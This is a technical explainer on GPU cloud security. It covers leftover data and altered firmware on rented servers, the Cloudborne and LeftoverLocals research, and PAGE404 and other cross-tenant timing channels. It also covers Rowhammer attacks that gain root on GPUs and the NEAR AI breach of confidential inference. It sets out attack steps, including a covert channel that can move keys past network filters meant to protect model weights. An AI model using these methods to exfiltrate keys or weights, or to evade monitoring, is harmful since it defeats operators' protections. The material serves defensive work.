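| Part of the server | What may remain | Does a new operating system clear it? | What clears it |
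|---|---|---|---|
| Local disks | Datasets, checkpoints, keys | Only what it overwrites | Erasing every disk, or destroying the key that encrypts it |
| Main memory | Tokens, decrypted files | Not reliably | Overwriting it at startup, or cutting the power |
| GPU memory | Weights, training data | Not reliably | A reset that clears the memory, or cutting the power |
| GPU firmware | Altered code | No | Reinstalling and checking the firmware |
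| Motherboard firmware | Altered code and settings | No | Reinstalling it from outside the server, and resetting the settings |
| BMC | Altered code, accounts, logs | No | Reinstalling its firmware and changing its passwords |
| DPU | Altered operating system, firmware and network rules | No | Reinstalling all of its software through its own management port |

Memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, but a quick restart may not cut the power. Servers therefore have a setting that makes the motherboard's firmware overwrite main memory before the next operating system starts. GPU memory is on separate chips and needs its own reset.

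In the hypothetical spot job, each node's GPUs hold about 61 GB of the model's training state, and its disks may hold customer records. Any records left behind stay valuable after a one-hour token left in memory has expired.

Braun said one of Fly.io's concerns was malware that persists in GPU firmware. Data-centre GPUs generally run only firmware signed by the manufacturer, so an attacker would first have to bypass that check. But on a DPU in its default mode, the customer may be able to replace the software without exploiting any flaw.

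### Who controls a BlueField DPU

NVIDIA's BlueField is a data processing unit (DPU) with an Arm processor and its own baseboard management controller (BMC). Providers use it to run firewalls and keep customers' networks apart, so that a customer with root access to the server still can't change the rules. Nanos and colleagues say NVIDIA's reference design practically requires the card for connections to storage and external networks.

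However, NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation* classifies the default mode of its DPU models as "host-trusted". In this mode, the card's processor controls the server's network traffic, but the server's administrator can update the card's firmware and change its mode. The administrator may also have access to RShim, a direct link between the server and the card. In the setup NVIDIA documents for this mode, the server can use RShim to restart the card's processor and install a new operating system on it.

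This is convenient for a company that owns its servers, because the same staff manage both computers. But on rented bare metal, the customer is the administrator, and the card is supposed to restrict what the customer can do.

A customer renting the server could abuse this access by switching the DPU to NIC mode. On a BlueField-3, this turns off the Arm processor and leaves an ordinary network adapter, so the DPU's firewall and network rules stop working. The damage depends on what other barriers the provider has. In the design that NVIDIA's *Overview* describes for its provider software, Infra Controller, only the DPU separates customers' Ethernet traffic, and the switches keep the same settings when customers change. This design is safe only if customers can't reconfigure the DPU, so Infra Controller restricts their access to it.

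A customer could also install altered software on the card and return the server. The software would survive a reinstall because it is stored on the card, not on the server's disks. It could copy or redirect the next customer's network traffic, although encryption would hide most of the contents.

The risk is greater if the server also starts from a disk that the card provides, as in NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with HBN and SNAP*. An altered card could then change the new operating system as the server loads it. To avoid giving customers a chance to alter the card, the guide's design treats the server as untrusted and manages the card over a separate network.

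Zero-trust mode takes control of the card away from the server's administrator. It can block five things:

- claiming ownership of the card's network ports
- reading its hardware counters
- using its tracer, a diagnostic tool
- connecting through RShim
- installing firmware from the server

The provider can set these restrictions individually, so it should check that RShim and firmware installation are both blocked. The server's administrator can't turn zero-trust mode off, but someone who gets into the card's own operating system or BMC can. Customers can check the mode with an NVIDIA command that marks the setting as read-only when zero-trust mode is on.

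Nanos and colleagues looked for RShim from inside rented servers at "only a handful of providers" and found that at least one provider had left this link open. They don't report using it to change the card or finding changes that anyone else had made, so the open link isn't evidence of an attack. The sample is too small to show how common the mistake is.

The analysts also connect open RShim links with CVE-2025-23299, a flaw in a BlueField management interface that may let a highly privileged user run code. NVIDIA hasn't said that RShim is the affected part, so the connection is less certain. An attacker who can install a new operating system through RShim wouldn't need the flaw to run code.

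### Cloudborne and attacks on the BMC

In 2018, the security company Eclypsium showed that a change to a server's firmware could reach the next customer. Its researchers rented a bare-metal server from IBM's SoftLayer service, installed BMC firmware that differed from the original by a single bit, in a comment in a text file, and added a BMC user with administrator rights. They then returned the server and rented others from a different account until they got the same one back, which they recognised by its serial number. They had chosen a data centre with few servers of that type to make this easier.

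IBM had removed the extra user but left the changed firmware, the BMC's logs and its root password in place. A new customer could see from the logs what the previous one had done, and anyone who had learned the password could use it against later customers.

A customer with root access can send commands to the baseboard management controller (BMC) from inside the server without a BMC password. The BMC can still reject altered firmware by checking its signature, but not all BMCs did this. Eclypsium, which named the method Cloudborne, made a harmless one-bit change to the firmware and reported no criminal use of the method.

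Eclypsium reported the problem to IBM in September 2018 and published the research in February 2019. IBM acknowledged that a customer could overwrite the firmware, according to Tech Monitor, but considered the problem low-severity. Eclypsium rated it 9.3 out of 10 because a baseboard management controller (BMC) can read the server's memory and send data out over the network. The Register (2019) pointed out that Eclypsium sells firmware security products.

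IBM announced that it would reinstall the firmware on every BMC before giving a server to another customer, even if the BMC already showed the latest version. It would also erase the logs and change the passwords. Eclypsium had still not seen these measures in place on 16 February, ten days before it published. Reinstalling the firmware regardless of the version shown was the right response, because Eclypsium's altered copy would presumably have shown the same version number as the original.

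Attackers have since used a different BMC flaw. CVE-2024-54085, which became public in March 2025, affects MegaRAC, BMC software from AMI that several server manufacturers use. An attacker who can reach the management interface, over the network or from inside the server, can skip the login and take control. The flaw has the highest possible severity score, 10. CISA added it to its catalogue of exploited flaws in June 2025, but did not identify the attackers or say whether they had reached GPU servers. AMI's fix reached servers only after manufacturers built it into their firmware and operators installed it.

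A provider can reduce the risk from such flaws by blocking customers' access to the BMC. Infra Controller blocks access from inside the server as well as over the network. Customers who need the server's console go through a separate service that checks they are currently renting the server. According to NVIDIA, version 2.1 can also change BMC passwords while a server has no customer. Some providers in the 2026 tests had left their BMC networks open to customers.

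### LeftoverLocals and data in GPU memory

A GPU can also hold data from a program that has finished. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (January 2024) described GPUs that didn't clear their local memory between programs. Local memory is a small, fast working area inside the chip. To test a GPU, the researchers had one program fill this memory with a known value and a second program read it without writing to it first. If the second program found the value, the GPU was vulnerable.

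The researchers found the flaw on GPUs from Apple, Qualcomm and AMD, and Google confirmed it on some from Imagination. NVIDIA and Arm said their products weren't affected, and the researchers saw no leak on the Intel hardware they tested. Earlier academic work had found similar leaks on NVIDIA GPUs, which may be why NVIDIA had already dealt with the problem.

The amount depended on the size of the chip. An AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a graphics card for PCs, has 84 compute units with 64 KB of local memory each. The researchers tested it with a language model that performs its calculations in about 33 layers:

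84 × 64 KB ≈ 5.5 MB per GPU program

33 × 5.5 MB ≈ 181 MB per question to the model

To reconstruct the model's answer, the attacker first identified the model from fragments of its weights and downloaded a public copy. They then repeated the last layer's calculation on the 4 KB of data that had entered it. Some words came out wrong or missing, but the text was readable. To simplify the demonstration, the researchers had replaced one routine in the victim's software with a more typical version.

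The attacker's program had to run on the GPU at the same time as the victim's, so the experiment did not test successive customers. The program also read only local memory, which is tiny compared with an H100's 80 GB of main memory. But the attack shows that providers can't assume every GPU clears its memory between users.

AMD began releasing fixes in May 2024. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* describes a new mode that stops programs from running on the GPU at the same time and clears leftover data between them. Administrators have to turn it on, and it can slow the GPU down. The affected products include the MI210, MI250 and MI300X data-centre accelerators. Firmware that protects virtual machines sharing an MI210 from each other arrived only in June 2025, almost 17 months after the flaw became public.

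Memory also has to be cleared before another program can read it. One open-source driver for AMD GPUs cleared local memory after each program, but as a separate task, so an attacker's program could run before the clearing task and read the data. A provider could similarly expose a customer's data by giving the next customer access to a server before erasing is complete.

### A safe handover

For a bare-metal GPU server, a provider could proceed as follows:

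1. Remove the old customer's access and revoke every credential issued to the server, including tokens for storage. Move the server to an isolated management network.
2. Erase all local disks or destroy their encryption keys. Clear the TPM too, a security chip that may store keys.
3. Overwrite main memory and reset the GPUs in a way that clears their memory. If no reliable reset is available, cut the power for long enough.
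4. Reinstall the firmware of the motherboard, BMC, GPUs and DPU, including the DPU's operating system, and change the BMC password. Do this from outside the server, and check the result against known good copies.
5. Install a new operating system, test the server, and admit the next customer only if every step has succeeded.

Revocation comes first because wiping the server doesn't affect copied credentials. The customer has to revoke any that the provider didn't issue.

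Steps two and three also depend on firmware that the previous customer may have altered. A disk's firmware carries out the erase command, and the motherboard's firmware overwrites the memory. Altered firmware could report success without erasing the data. A provider that finds altered firmware in step four should repair it and then repeat the erasure.

NVIDIA's *Tenant Lifecycle Cleanup* describes how Infra Controller automates a similar process. Providers don't have to use this software, and the documentation doesn't show how many do.

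| Task | What Infra Controller does |
|---|---|
| Old customer's access | Removes the customer's network and returns the server to the management network |
| Local disks | Erases them, and keeps the server out of service if erasing an NVMe disk (a fast solid-state drive) fails |
| Main memory | Checks that the setting for overwriting it is on |
| GPU memory | Has no separate step |
| Firmware | Leaves the provider to check that versions match its standard; reinstalling is a manual step for providers whose policy requires it |
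| Final check | Can compare the software that started with approved versions, if the provider has enabled this |

The disk erasure is the strongest part of this process. The memory check is weaker because it confirms only that the server has an instruction to overwrite its memory. The restarts during cleanup may clear the GPUs' memory even without the missing step, but a provider should test this on its own hardware.

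The firmware check has a more serious weakness, because a provider that only compared version numbers would probably have missed the BMC firmware that Eclypsium altered. Measured boot, the final check in the table, could detect such a change because it records a digital fingerprint of each piece of software as the server starts. But it helps only if it covers the altered part, and NVIDIA also offers a permissive mode in which the provider sets the policy for handling the results.

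### What cloud providers and NIST recommend

AWS relies more on preventing changes than on repairing them afterwards. It moved networking, storage and management to separate cards that customers can't control. Its security chip stops the server from rewriting its own firmware, even when customers rent bare metal. AWS also encrypts the local NVMe disks of its current machines with keys that it destroys when the customer stops or terminates the machine. Google encrypts local disks automatically and uses its own Titan chip to check firmware when a server starts.

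Smaller providers usually buy standard servers, so they have to get the same protection from settings and procedures. Lium, a marketplace for rented GPUs, for example, encrypts each customer's home directory by default so that disks left over from a rental are unreadable, according to Lium's *Pod Security*. This doesn't protect a running container, so Lium advises customers to assume an ordinary container is compromised and to replace any secrets they used in it as soon as they finish.

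NIST's guidance on erasing media, revised in September 2025, describes three levels. Clearing protects data from ordinary recovery tools, purging protects it even from laboratory methods, and destruction also makes the device unusable. A provider that wants to reuse its disks should therefore purge them. Destroying an encryption key can count as purging if the data was always encrypted and no copy of the key remains.

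This guidance is about data left on storage devices, so a provider could follow it and still pass on a machine with an altered BMC. NIST's separate 2018 guidelines for firmware call for protecting it from unauthorised changes, detecting any that occur and restoring a trusted copy.

### Why spot machines leave less time

A provider usually takes back a spot machine to give its capacity to another customer, who may already be waiting. In the invented job, each machine lasts about 33 hours. If a full handover takes two hours, the provider can't rent out the machine for almost 6% of the time. With a one-year reservation, the same two hours would be about 0.02%. At $5 per GPU-hour, each handover of an eight-GPU server costs the provider $80 in lost rent, or $8,000 for the 100 machines that the job loses over ten days. NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation* lists cleaning between customers among the reasons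 that bare metal costs more than virtual machines.

Providers are therefore most likely to keep the faster steps. Overwriting a 3.84 TB disk at 4 GB per second takes 16 minutes, while destroying its encryption key takes seconds. The command that NVIDIA uses for NVMe disks destroys the key. Reinstalling firmware takes longer and occasionally leaves a server unable to start, so a provider in a hurry may check only the version number. Cutting the power completely may require a technician in the data centre.

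Most spot machines are virtual, which makes them easier to clean between customers. The customer normally can't reach the BMC, the DPU's management system or the motherboard's firmware without escaping from the virtual machine. The provider still has to clear the memory and local disks, and reset any GPU that it assigned directly to the customer. A provider that rents out bare metal at spot prices has to complete every step each time, or block customers' access to the firmware well enough that reinstalling it less often is safe.

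The company can't do much cleaning itself with 30 seconds' warning, but it can have each new node create a random encryption key for its local disks and keep the key only in memory. When the node loses power, the key disappears, and the customer records on its disks become unreadable even if the provider never erases them.

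## PAGE404: what tenants can learn through shared hardware

Two customers who use the same machine at the same time can learn about each other even if neither can read the other's files or memory. When one customer's work slows down shared hardware, the other can measure the delay. In October 2026, researchers used such delays in an attack they called PAGE404 to send messages between partitions of an NVIDIA GPU that were supposed to be isolated.

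In a covert channel, a program that already has a secret deliberately causes delays, and a second program decodes them. The first program can send any message this way, including a key. In a side channel, a spy measures delays that the victim's normal work causes. The spy needs no cooperation, but learns only what happens to affect the timing.

### How MIG divides a GPU

Small models leave much of a large GPU idle. *Towards Efficient and Practical GPU Multitasking in the Era of LLM* (Xing, Qiao et al., 2025) reports that utilisation can be as low as 10% for inference. Providers can let several customers' programs take turns on one GPU, which is called time-slicing, or run them at the same time with Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which NVIDIA introduced with the A100 in 2020.

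MIG divides one GPU into up to seven instances. Each instance has its own processors, memory and memory controllers, and its own part of the L2 cache, a fast store for recently used data. As Gu, Levine and colleagues (2026) explain in *Behind Bars*, this separation is meant to keep users of different instances from slowing each other down or spying on each other. NVIDIA claims that the second generation of MIG, introduced with the H100 in 2022, prevents attacks through the cache.

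### Shared counters on the GH200

NVIDIA's GH200 combines a GPU with a 72-core Arm processor. The GPU can read the processor's main memory directly, but its own memory is faster. The hardware therefore counts how often the GPU reads each region of main memory. After 256 reads of a region, it alerts the driver, which moves the 64 KB page in use to GPU memory.

Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, found that the GPU has only 256 of these counters, in eight groups of 32, and that all MIG instances share them. Each counter covers 2 MB of main memory. When a group runs out of counters, a newly used region takes over the counter of an older one, whose count is lost. One tenant can therefore erase another's count. The researchers used this to send one bit at a time:

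1. The receiver reads one of its own pages almost 256 times and pauses.
2. To send a 1, the sender reads enough of its own pages to take over the receiver's counter. To send a 0, it does nothing.
3. The receiver reads its page a few more times. If the page moves to GPU memory, which makes reading it faster, the count has survived and the bit is 0. If the page stays where it was, the bit is 1.

This channel carried about 8,500 bits per second with a 1.5% error rate. Using two groups of counters raised the speed to 15,500 bits per second and the error rate to about 5%. A second covert channel used delays in the driver, which all instances on a GH200 also share. It reached 8,100 bits per second with a 4% error rate, but only about half of the attempts worked. The researchers needed a modified driver to work out how the counters were arranged, but an attacker who already knows the arrangement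 needs only ordinary user rights.

### What PAGE404 revealed about other tenants

A spy using the counters as a side channel could tell ten test programs apart with 94% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. However, the researchers had altered the programs to keep their data in main memory. The counters don't track data in the GPU's own memory, so a program that keeps all its data there wouldn't leak in this way.

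The spy could also use delays in the driver to identify unaltered programs. It was up to 94% accurate at identifying which of 20 small language models was running, and 89% accurate at distinguishing 25 processor benchmarks, even though these didn't use the GPU. It could recognise only programs it had recorded beforehand. When the researchers made the recordings on one provider's machine and tested them on another's, accuracy for the 20 models fell to 72%.

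Nazaraliyev and colleagues could also estimate the combined length of a language model's prompt and answer to within 4.6 tokens on average. The prompts had only 8 to 18 tokens and the answers had 9 to 128, so the attack mainly measured the answer's length. The test used 20 prompts and one small model, Gemma 3 1B, which handled one request at a time and took nearly 40 seconds to write 128 tokens. The estimate would probably be much worse on a busy service that answers many users at once.

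NVIDIA told the researchers that it didn't consider the findings a security issue. It called the leak coarse-grained and said that tenants who don't trust each other don't share NVLink. The researchers replied that their attack doesn't require a shared NVLink connection. They added that tenants on machines with several GH200s could still delay each other through the driver.

NVIDIA's description fits the side channels, which revealed no text, weights or keys, but not the covert channel, which can carry any data. The researchers also outlined a finer side channel, which relies on the fact that a count can survive after a program ends. A spy could raise a shared counter to just below 256, let the victim run, and then work out how many reads the victim had made. The researchers suggest giving each instance its own counters and separating the driver's work by instance. NVIDIA's virtual-GPU software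 separates drivers, but it doesn't yet support Arm machines such as the GH200.

### Leaks across the divided cache

The H100 has a different leak, in a part of the GPU that MIG does divide. Gu and colleagues confirmed that a program in one instance can't push another instance's data out of the cache. But they found that during a memory barrier, which keeps a program's memory operations in the right order, one type of read took longer everywhere on the GPU, including in other instances.

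The driver triggers a barrier whenever a program starts a new calculation on the GPU. A spy could follow these starts by timing its own reads. The pattern showed which language model was running and roughly how many tokens it read and wrote. It also showed which of several known graphs (networks of linked data) a program was analysing. The researchers told NVIDIA in June 2025, and NVIDIA asked them to keep the findings confidential until October.

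### Separate GPUs in one server

A customer with a whole GPU may still share other parts of the server, though not the GPU's cache or counters. *NVBleed* (2025) showed leaks through the NVLink connections between GPUs. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, November 2026) described a leak between GPUs that have no NVLink.

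The spy's program runs on one GPU and times its reads from the server's main memory. The reads slow down when another GPU writes to many pages of that memory. A cooperating sender transmitted 20 bits per second by starting and stopping such writes. The first message, 512 bits long, arrived without errors, and three later ones had error rates of 1% to 2%. At 100 bits per second, about 9% of the bits were wrong.

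The researchers also used the delays to estimate how long a language model's answers were and whether it had refused a request, since refusals are often shorter. These attacks worked only under certain conditions:

- Both GPUs had to use the same memory controller. In one test, a victim on the spy's controller slowed its reads by 336 nanoseconds, and a victim on a different controller slowed them by 0.3.
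- The victim had to write to main memory steadily, as it may do if its model is too large for the GPU's own memory.
- Other work had to keep main memory busy. The spy could create this load itself, but the provider might notice.
- Requests had to arrive one at a time, at least a couple of seconds apart.

Even then, the spy could separate one request from the next in only six of nine fresh runs with the larger models. It could not detect refusals on Mistral-7B, which answered most of the forbidden prompts at full length. The researchers also tested four configurations of vLLM with LMCache, software that companies use to serve models. They detected no leak, probably because this software writes to main memory in short bursts.

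A provider can nearly eliminate the leak by giving tenants GPUs that use different memory controllers. Switching off the IOMMU also removed the signal in one test, but a server needs the IOMMU to limit which memory its GPUs can access.

### How long a theft would take

At PAGE404's 8,500 bits per second, a cooperating program would need decades to send 2 TB of model weights, but only a moment to send a 320-bit key:

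2 TB × 8 = 16 trillion bits; 16 trillion ÷ 8,500 ≈ 1.9 billion seconds, or about 60 years

320 ÷ 8,500 ≈ 0.04 seconds

| Covert channel | Bits per second | Error rate | 320-bit key | 2 TB of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAGE404, one group of counters | 8,500 | 1.5% | 0.04 seconds | 60 years |
| PAGE404, two groups of counters | 15,500 | About 5% | 0.02 seconds | 33 years |
| PAGE404, driver delays | 8,100 | 4% | 0.04 seconds | 63 years |
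| Separate GPUs, shared main memory | 20 | 0–2% | 16 seconds | 25,000 years |

At an error rate of 1.5%, about five of the key's 320 bits would be wrong. The sender would have to repeat the key or add an error-correcting code, but the transfer would still take well under a second.

These times assume that the sending program already has the key, and such a program can usually send it over the internet. A covert channel is useful mainly when the operator blocks or monitors outgoing traffic, and the thief also needs a receiving program on the same GPU or server. The channel would add only about 0.1% to an upload cap of 6 Mbit/s, so it hardly weakens the cap's protection of model weights. But it could carry a long-lived storage key past every network filter.

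### Rowhammer attacks on GPU memory

Rowhammer attacks are more dangerous than these timing channels because they change what is in memory. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. If a program accesses one row rapidly enough, charge leaks from the neighbouring rows and some of their bits flip. Researchers have known this about ordinary computer memory for more than a decade.

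*GPUHammer* (2025) showed the first Rowhammer bit flips on an NVIDIA GPU, the RTX A6000. The researchers found eight flips across four sections of memory, after testing each for 30 hours. They used flips like these to make AI models less accurate. They found none on an A100 or on a laptop's RTX 3080.

A year later, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) showed in *GPUBreach* that the same kind of bit flip could give an attacker control of the whole machine. They attacked the page tables, which record what part of GPU memory each program may use. Flipping a bit in their own program's table let the program edit that table and give itself access to all GPU memory. They could then read encryption keys and model weights belonging to other programs that took turns on the same GPU. By corrupting the driver's data in main memory, they also gained root access to the server, even with the IOMMU on.

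At first, error-correcting code (ECC) stopped these attacks. ECC stores extra bits with the data. On these GPUs it can correct one wrong bit in every 16 bytes and detect two, but three may go unnoticed. NVIDIA recommended turning it on, but it can slow a GPU by up to 10% and takes up about 6% of its memory. The researchers found two cloud providers that left it off by default.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then defeated ECC by hammering the memory much harder. With ECC off, the attack caused between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. With ECC on, enough double and triple errors remained to gain root access on an A6000. ECC detected the double errors, but the GPU took about 10 milliseconds to stop, during which the attacker's program could use the corrupted data. An attacker could also crash the GPU about once an hour, and recovery in a cloud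 can take up to 20 minutes.

| Attack | GPUs with bit flips | ECC | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer, 2025 | RTX A6000 | Stops it | Made AI models less accurate |
| GPUBreach, 2026 | RTX A6000 | Stops it | Read other programs' GPU memory; gained root on the server |
| GPUThor, 2026 | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | Doesn't reliably stop it | Crashed the GPU; gained root on the server |

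All four are workstation cards with GDDR6 memory, and some clouds rent them out. The A100 and H100 use HBM instead. When GPUBreach appeared, nobody had shown a Rowhammer attack on server GPUs with HBM, but that doesn't prove they are safe. According to the GPUBreach paper, NVIDIA's notice suggests that several generations of its GPUs may be affected, including Hopper, the H100's generation.

NVIDIA updated its advice in August 2026. According to a summary by OSG (2026), a US consortium for shared research computing, operators should turn on both ECC and the IOMMU, watch for memory errors and unexpected GPU resets, and use data-centre GPUs for more sensitive work. NVIDIA says a properly configured IOMMU can block or greatly limit the route to the server, but GPUBreach got past an active IOMMU, so a provider shouldn't rely on it alone. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia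 recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the GPUThor researchers planned to publish their attack code on 15 November.

### When a whole GPU or server is worth the cost

Timing channels hardly threaten large training jobs. The hypothetical spot job fills its nodes, so no other tenant can measure delays or receive signals there. A job that uses only half a server may reveal when it saves checkpoints, because its GPUs write to main memory for some time during each save. Song and colleagues expect such writes to leak information but didn't test them.

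Services that run small models on shared GPUs are more exposed. Another tenant on the same GPU may learn which model a company uses, when the service is busy and how long the model's answers are. This matters little for a public chatbot, but it could matter for a law firm if a sudden rise in activity shows that it is working on a deal, or for any service whose users expect a model's refusals to stay private.

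At $5 per GPU-hour, a customer who needs only a seventh of a GPU would pay the following for a month of 730 hours:

One of seven MIG instances: about $520

A whole GPU: $3,650

A whole server with eight GPUs: $29,200

Few customers would pay seven times as much for a whole GPU just to hide the length of their answers. MIG is reasonable for colleagues, or for strangers whose activity isn't sensitive. A whole GPU is worth the price if a customer needs to hide which model it runs or when, as long as neighbouring GPUs use other memory controllers. It is also worth the price if the customer runs code it doesn't fully trust next to valuable keys and relies on network filters to stop the keys from leaking.

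If strangers can run their own code on GDDR6 cards, each stranger should have a whole server, or at least a virtual machine with its own GPU. An attacker who gained root through the driver would then probably control only that virtual machine, as would one who escaped from a container. Time-slicing, where programs take turns on a GPU, isn't a substitute, because GPUBreach stole keys from a program that was taking turns with the attacker's. Xing and colleagues recommend time-slicing for keeping one program's crash from affecting another.

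## Confidential computing and the NEAR AI breach of November 2026

A customer who rents a whole server doesn't share it with other customers, but the provider can usually still read its memory. Confidential computing aims to prevent this. The processor and the GPUs keep a job's data in protected memory that the machine's operator can't read, and they sign evidence of which software is running. NEAR AI sells access to AI models protected in this way. In November 2026 an intruder got into one of its servers through a flaw in the software that runs the models, and could have read customers' confidential requests without breaking the hardware protection.

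### How a protected job gets its decryption key

The protected area is called a trusted execution environment (TEE). On current servers it is usually a whole virtual machine, which Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP shields from the hypervisor. NVIDIA's H100 has a matching protected mode, which shipped in 2023, according to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk. In May 2025 Google announced Kubernetes nodes that use it. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs also have such a mode.

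Suppose the company with the spot job encrypts its customer records before uploading them and keeps the decryption key on its own key server. A node then gets the key as follows:

1. The provider starts a confidential virtual machine from the company's image. The processor encrypts the machine's main memory with a key that the hypervisor can't read.
2. The GPUs start in protected mode, in which the host can't read their memory.
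3. The driver in the virtual machine agrees on temporary keys with each GPU. From then on, they encrypt the data they send each other.
4. The virtual machine creates a new key pair and asks the processor and GPUs for signed reports. The processor's report contains digital fingerprints of the software that started. It also contains a fingerprint of the new public key and of a random number from the key server, so nobody can reuse an old report.
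5. The key server checks the signatures and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved versions. If everything matches, it encrypts the decryption key with the new public key and sends it.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the records in protected memory. It encrypts each checkpoint before writing it to storage.

The signed reports and the check on them are called attestation. Services differ in what their reports cover. On Lium's confidential nodes, a report covers the node's operating system and the program that starts containers, but not the customer's container. A company can use the report to confirm that the node is genuine, but because every customer's container on the node can request one, the company needs another way to tell its own container from a neighbour's. All these containers run inside the node's single protected virtual machine, so a neighbour who escaped from one,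 through a flaw like NVIDIAScape, would probably be inside the same protection as the company's container.

A GPU that nobody has tampered with can also fail attestation. NVIDIA repairs some H100-generation GPUs by permanently disabling faulty memory channels, which changes the hardware measurements in the attestation report and may cause the check to fail with some older drivers. A spot job that received such a GPU would have to request another node or update the driver.

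### Several GPUs, several nodes and the cost

A GPU in protected mode calculates at nearly its normal speed. Most of the delay comes from encrypting data as it leaves the chip and decrypting it at the other end.

The H100 doesn't encrypt NVLink traffic between GPUs, but a provider can keep other customers off those links by assigning all eight GPUs of a server to one confidential virtual machine. Blackwell GPUs can encrypt the traffic. The job normally has to encrypt traffic between nodes itself. A confidential virtual machine blocks outside devices, including most network cards, from accessing its memory, so the job usually has to copy the encrypted data to unprotected memory before the card can send it.

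Each node also proves only its own state. If the spot job let any new machine join, an impostor could receive the model through ordinary training traffic without asking for the decryption key. The key server should therefore also give each approved node a certificate, and the other 15 should refuse to exchange data with any machine without one.

Inference on a single GPU moves little data. A prompt of 1,000 tokens is about 4 KB of text, and the answer is similar in size. NEAR AI claims a typical delay of 5 to 10 percent, which is not an independent measurement. A model split across several GPUs has to exchange data between them for every token, so it may slow down more.

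Training across nodes moves far more. In the spot job, the corrections for 70 billion parameters take up 140 GB at two bytes each. With a common method of combining them, each of the 16 nodes sends almost twice that amount at every step:

2 × 15/16 × 140 GB ≈ 262 GB

Eight network cards at 400 Gbit/s each: 262 ÷ 400 GB per second ≈ 0.7 seconds

Encryption by the processor at an assumed 20 GB per second: 262 ÷ 20 ≈ 13 seconds

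The job can hide part of this delay by sending corrections while it calculates others, and hardware that encrypts at full network speed would remove most of it. But a figure for a chatbot on one GPU is almost useless for estimating the slowdown in a training run on 128 GPUs.

### What a rented machine can no longer reveal

Lium says that the company that owns the server can read the customer's files, environment variables and memory in an ordinary rented container, watch unencrypted traffic and replace the container. On a confidential node, the company can't read the memory or the files.

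The next customer can't read anything left in main memory or on the disks, because it is encrypted with keys that disappeared with the virtual machine. The H100's memory isn't encrypted, so the GPU still has to clear that memory before the provider assigns the GPU to another customer.

Attestation also helps against a provider's standing access. If somebody adds the provider's SSH key to the image, the fingerprint changes and the key server doesn't release the decryption key. The check doesn't help if the company has approved an image that already contains a provider's maintenance tool with root access.

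With attestation, the spot job's replacement nodes can get the decryption key without a person's approval, just as they can get tokens with workload identity. Workload identity relies on the cloud platform to vouch for the job, while attestation relies on the chip makers to vouch for the machine, so a dishonest employee at the provider can't simply register a false machine.

The company has to keep the list of approved versions up to date, or an old image with the NVIDIAScape flaw will still pass. Unlike a one-hour token, the decryption key doesn't expire, so the company should use a separate key for each dataset and each training run.

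### The intrusion at NEAR AI

NEAR AI runs open models on servers with hardware protection from Intel and NVIDIA. In its confidential mode, the user's device encrypts the prompt, and only software inside the trusted execution environment (TEE) decrypts it. Jones (2025), in *Startups bet on encrypted AI to win over privacy-wary users*, reported that this was supposed to keep model providers from viewing chats or accidentally leaking them, but that users still had to trust Intel's and NVIDIA's hardware.

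They had to trust the model server too. NEAR AI used SGLang, an open-source program that loads a model and answers requests. SGLang has to work on readable prompts, so it runs inside the TEE. In its incident report of 9 November, NEAR AI (2026) said that an attacker used a flaw in SGLang to run code on one inference server and moved from there to other systems.

| What the attacker reached | Inside the TEE? | What NEAR AI reported |
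|---|---|---|
| Requests on one server on 8 November, including confidential ones | Yes | The attacker could have observed them |
| 18 AI agents on an older system | No | The attacker took chat history, settings and logs |
| Account details of about 100 users of Private Chat, a discontinued product | Not stated | The attacker downloaded them |
| Two customers' API keys | Not stated | The keys were exposed in logs |

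NEAR AI found no sign that the attacker had read stored Private Chat conversations or uploaded files. It revoked all sessions and administrator credentials, replaced the agents' tokens and patched SGLang on every inference server. It hasn't explained how the attacker got from the inference server to the internal systems. If that server held credentials for those systems, it was another machine with more access than its work required.

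The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) lists other details that NEAR AI hasn't disclosed. The company hasn't given the flaw's catalogue number or the affected versions. It told users who hadn't heard from it that they didn't need to do anything, but didn't say whether it had contacted the people whose requests passed through the server. The browser maker Brave sends some of its assistant's chats to a model at NEAR AI, and NEAR AI hasn't said whether the server handled any of them.

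Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, reconstructed more of the attack from NEAR AI's public code. SGLang has a function that updates a model's weights over the network and can run data it receives as code. An administrator password should protect this function, but NEAR AI's configuration never set one. That left only NEAR AI's own proxy, a program that filters incoming requests, between the function and the internet. A flaw in the proxy let the attacker's request through.

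NEAR AI's report mentions neither the missing password nor the flaw in the proxy. If Miller is right, NEAR AI could have stopped the attack with a password, even before anyone had fixed SGLang. Miller also dates the attack to between 6 and 8 November, so requests may have been exposed for longer than the one day NEAR AI reported.

The case resembles the attacks on Ray, whose job interface also accepted commands without a login. SGLang had a related problem in July 2026. According to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-15978* (2026), if an SGLang server had no API keys set, a stranger could make it send out all of its model's weights. Nobody has linked that flaw to NEAR AI, but a TEE wouldn't have stopped such a theft, because the approved software itself sends the weights.

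### Why attestation didn't keep the attacker out

Attestation identifies the software that a machine has started, but doesn't test it for flaws. NEAR AI's servers could have produced a correct report, showing the expected SGLang version and configuration, while the function for updating weights was open. The attacker's code arrived later and ran inside a program that had already passed the check. Such a report normally covers what was loaded at the start, so the intrusion wouldn't necessarily have changed it.

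NEAR AI acknowledged this limit and said it would examine the software inside the TEE as rigorously as the TEE itself. It also publishes its code and settings so that outsiders can compare them with the attestation reports. Outside reviewers came close to preventing the breach. According to Miller, reviewers at teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI's service, noted in August that SGLang's control functions required no password, and in September that only the proxy protected them. They didn't notice that one of the functions could run code or that the proxy had a flaw.

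Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software that several of these services use. It dates from 2025 and covers only dstack, the layer that runs containers inside the TEE. He has found no private inference provider that pays people to report flaws. Because the code was published, attackers and defenders had the same information, and in this case an attacker made better use of it.

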